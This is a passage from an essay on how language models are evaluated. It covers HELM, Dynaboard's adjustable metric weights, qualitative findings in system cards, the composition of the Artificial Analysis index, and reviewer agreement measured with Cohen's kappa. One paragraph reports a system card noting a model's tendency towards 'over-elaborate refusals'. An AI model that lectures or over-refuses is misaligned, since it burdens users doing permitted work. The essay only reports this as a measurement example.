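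By December 2025, Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) summarized each model with a mean score, such as 0.786 for the best model with downloadable weights. Stanford still published every question and answer, so anyone who read them could recover most of what the mean leaves out. HELM's active development ended on 1 June 2026. Volunteers maintain the software, but according to HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, they will add no new evaluations to the leaderboards.

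### Letting users set the weights

Reporting metrics separately lets users decide which ones matter. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) treats each HELM metric as a voter that ranks the models, and users can give more votes to the metrics they care about. A cautious user can give toxicity five votes and bias and fairness three each, while one who needs speed can give efficiency six and accuracy four.

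Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues built a leaderboard on this principle, *Dynaboard*, in 2021, following Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's call to report the resources models use. Developers uploaded the model itself instead of its answers. The platform then measured each model's performance, speed, memory use, fairness and robustness on identical hardware, and users could re-rank the models by changing the weight given to each measure.

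To add gigabytes to percentage points, the researchers needed an exchange rate. They sorted the models by performance, compared each with the next one down, and averaged the results:

$$\text{rate for memory} = \text{average of } \frac{|\text{difference in memory}|}{|\text{difference in performance}|}$$

The natural language inference leaderboard used the F-measure for performance. The published figures for seven entries give rates of about 12 gigabytes and about 4.9 examples per second for each point of F-measure.

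| | DeBERTa | ALBERT | Advantage | Value in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-measure | 69.54 | 67.29 | DeBERTa by 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Memory used (GB) | 5.71 | 2.18 | ALBERT by 3.53 | 3.53 / 12 = 0.29 |
| Examples a second | 7.41 | 9.60 | ALBERT by 2.19 | 2.19 / 4.9 = 0.45 |

By default, performance counted for half of the final score and each of the other four metrics for an eighth. DeBERTa therefore gained 1.13 points over ALBERT from performance, and ALBERT gained back 0.09 from memory and speed combined. Including small differences in fairness and robustness, the final scores were 38.83 for DeBERTa and 37.72 for ALBERT.

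The exchange rate for memory depends heavily on one pair of models. ALBERT and another model, T5, performed almost equally, differing by only 0.13 points, but their memory use differed by 8.44 gigabytes, a ratio of 65 gigabytes per point. None of the other five ratios was above 3. Without that pair, the rate would have been 1.4 gigabytes per point, and ALBERT's memory saving would have been worth 2.5 points instead of 0.29.

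Ma and colleagues stress that their rates are only a starting point for users to adjust. But a phone maker who cared only about performance and memory would have to give memory nearly eight times the weight of performance before ALBERT came out ahead, which few people would guess. It would be easier to ask users how many points they would give up to save a gigabyte.

With the default weights, DeBERTa came first on all four of Dynaboard's tasks, so the extra metrics did not change the winner. T5 ranked lower than usual because it was slow and used a lot of memory. The platform also ran HANS and HateCheck (a set of behavioural tests for hate speech), but neither affected the ranking. Dynaboard is poorly suited to current commercial models because it needs the model itself, which companies that sell access rarely hand over.

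### Reading the output

The most direct way to learn what a score omits is to read what the system wrote. In error analysis, people sort a sample of mistakes into categories and count them, as METR's staff did with AI-written patches. In expert review, people who know the work decide whether the result is good enough, as the maintainers did in METR's larger study. Both groups found faults that the automatic tests missed.

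AI companies have begun to publish some qualitative findings in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, includes what its abstract calls a "new, largely qualitative section". According to *Section 7*, an online summary, the section takes up 20 pages and contains observations by the company's staff. They offer these as illustrations, not evidence, because the public could not try the model. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* describes a small survey elsewhere in the card, in which one of 18 participants thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer.

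Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8, also from 2026, mentions a tendency towards "over-elaborate refusals". The remark is useful because a refusal rate counts a brief refusal and a long lecture equally. But unless someone counts the lectures, readers can't tell whether the next model gives fewer of them. The Mythos observations also come from the developer's own staff, who knew which model they were describing.

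Outsiders can do this work too. *HUMAINE*, a leaderboard from Prolific, a company that supplies human raters, collects structured judgements on several dimensions. Its researchers weight the results to match a chosen population, which addresses the problem that Arena's visitors are unusual. The main table still begins with a single score for each of the 27 models. The score is the expected number of points from one comparison with every other model, so the maximum is 26.

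### What companies and commentators quote in 2026

Two months after the Mythos card, Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5, calling it "state-of-the-art on nearly all tested benchmarks" in the opening paragraphs. Anthropic is only one company, but commentators also cite scores. The news article *GLM-5 Scales Up* put the Chinese model's position on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in its headline. In August, Willison pointed out that the small model Qwen 3.8 27B had scored 52 on the same index, level with a model he presumed was far larger, and called it "truly astonishing". Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the index, tests models independently. Its *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) summed up a busy week in July by counting the laboratories with a model above 50.

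The index is a composite, meaning a weighted average of several benchmarks. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives these weights for version 5.0.1:

| Category | What the tests cover |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work, 25% | Long office projects (15%), tasks in business software (5%), questions about long documents (5%) |
| Coding, 25% | Changes to open-source projects (15%), command-line tasks (10%) |
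| Science, 25% | Scientific work on a command line (15%), research-level physics (10%) |
| General, 25% | Factual knowledge (10%), not inventing answers (5%), difficult questions from many fields (10%) |

This keeps more information than GLUE did. A model gets no credit for a business task if it breaks a rule, however much of the task it completes. In the office projects, AI judges from three companies check facts and compare the quality of the analysis and presentation. Since June, Artificial Analysis (2026) has also reported the average cost, time and amount of text per task, so a buyer can weigh these against the score.

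The index also penalises invented answers, but cutting a model's rate of invention by 20 percentage points adds only one point to its total. Claude Opus 5 led in early August with 63, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reported that Opus 5 was more prone to inventing answers than the lower-ranked Fable 5, so someone looking up drug doses might reasonably prefer Fable 5.

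Artificial Analysis's overall score hides uneven abilities, as SPEC's old overall score for computers did. Raschka gives the example of Mistral Large 4, which scores 26.0 overall but 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science. Artificial Analysis publishes these category scores, but headlines usually omit them.

Totals are also hard to compare over time, because Artificial Analysis keeps replacing tests that have become too easy or outdated. Between June and November 2026, the index went from version 4.1 to 5.0.1. In one revision, Artificial Analysis replaced a banking test with the tasks in business software. Such changes delay saturation, but they also mean that scores of 55 in June and November come from different sets of tests.

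Artificial Analysis acknowledges that no index suits every use, and it now publishes separate ones for fields such as law, finance and medicine. *Capability Indexes Methodology* gives avoiding invented answers a 15% weight in the legal index but only 5% in the business operations index. This is a simpler version of Dynaboard's adjustable weights, with Artificial Analysis choosing the weights for each profession. It bases them on how often a capability appears in real work, which is different from how much the capability matters. For example, a lawyer may seldom need an obscure citation, but an invented one could lose the case.

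The test still does not include a user. In the office projects, a model receives the instructions and files and then works alone, so it cannot ask a colleague what the client meant. The medical index has no patients describing their own symptoms, which is where people in the Oxford trial ran into trouble. Sparck Jones's complaint therefore still applies to the most quoted number.

### Can anyone trust qualitative judgement?

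The field moved away from qualitative judgement in the 1980s because it was slow, hard to reproduce and open to favouritism. But DARPA's managers had been judging presentations rather than reading samples of output under agreed rules, so their failure is weak evidence about what careful reviewers can do.

Careful reading is slow, as the ATIS trial showed, and a person can't check thousands of answers every time a developer changes a model. But automatic evaluation can be expensive too, as HELM's bill shows, and some qualitative work needs doing only once. After a tester has spent an afternoon writing behavioural tests, for example, a computer can repeat them on every new version.

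Reproducibility is something researchers can measure. They give two reviewers the same material and the same error categories, then check how often they agree. Simple agreement can mislead when one category is much more common than the others, so statisticians often use Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{agreement expected by chance}}{1 - \text{agreement expected by chance}}$$

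The ATIS evaluators' 90% agreement is hard to interpret without knowing how common each verdict was. If two reviewers sort 100 mistakes and each calls 90 minor and 10 serious, they would agree on 82% by chance alone, since 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If they agree on 90%, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.08/0.18, or 0.44. They would agree on only five of the ten mistakes that each considers serious, which is a poor basis for deciding whether a system is safe to release.

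Agreement between raters varies a great deal. In the CheckList experiment, a new person rated the severity of the bugs and reached nearly the same totals as the people who had found them. That is encouraging, although totals can match even when individual ratings differ. WMT's annotators agreed poorly about English-to-Japanese translations despite using a standard procedure.

Blind review, which METR used for its larger study of patches, prevents much of the favouritism. METR also mixed in human patches, which showed how strict the reviewers were. An experienced reviewer may still recognise a model's style, and blinding can't stop a company from publishing only the findings it likes. Companies can also be selective about which automatic scores they publish, as the private testing on Arena showed.

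A company could use these safeguards in its system cards. Staff could read unlabelled answers from the old and new models, and two people could independently sort the faults into agreed categories. The company could then publish the counts, the level of agreement and a sample of the answers, so outsiders could look for the same faults in the next model.
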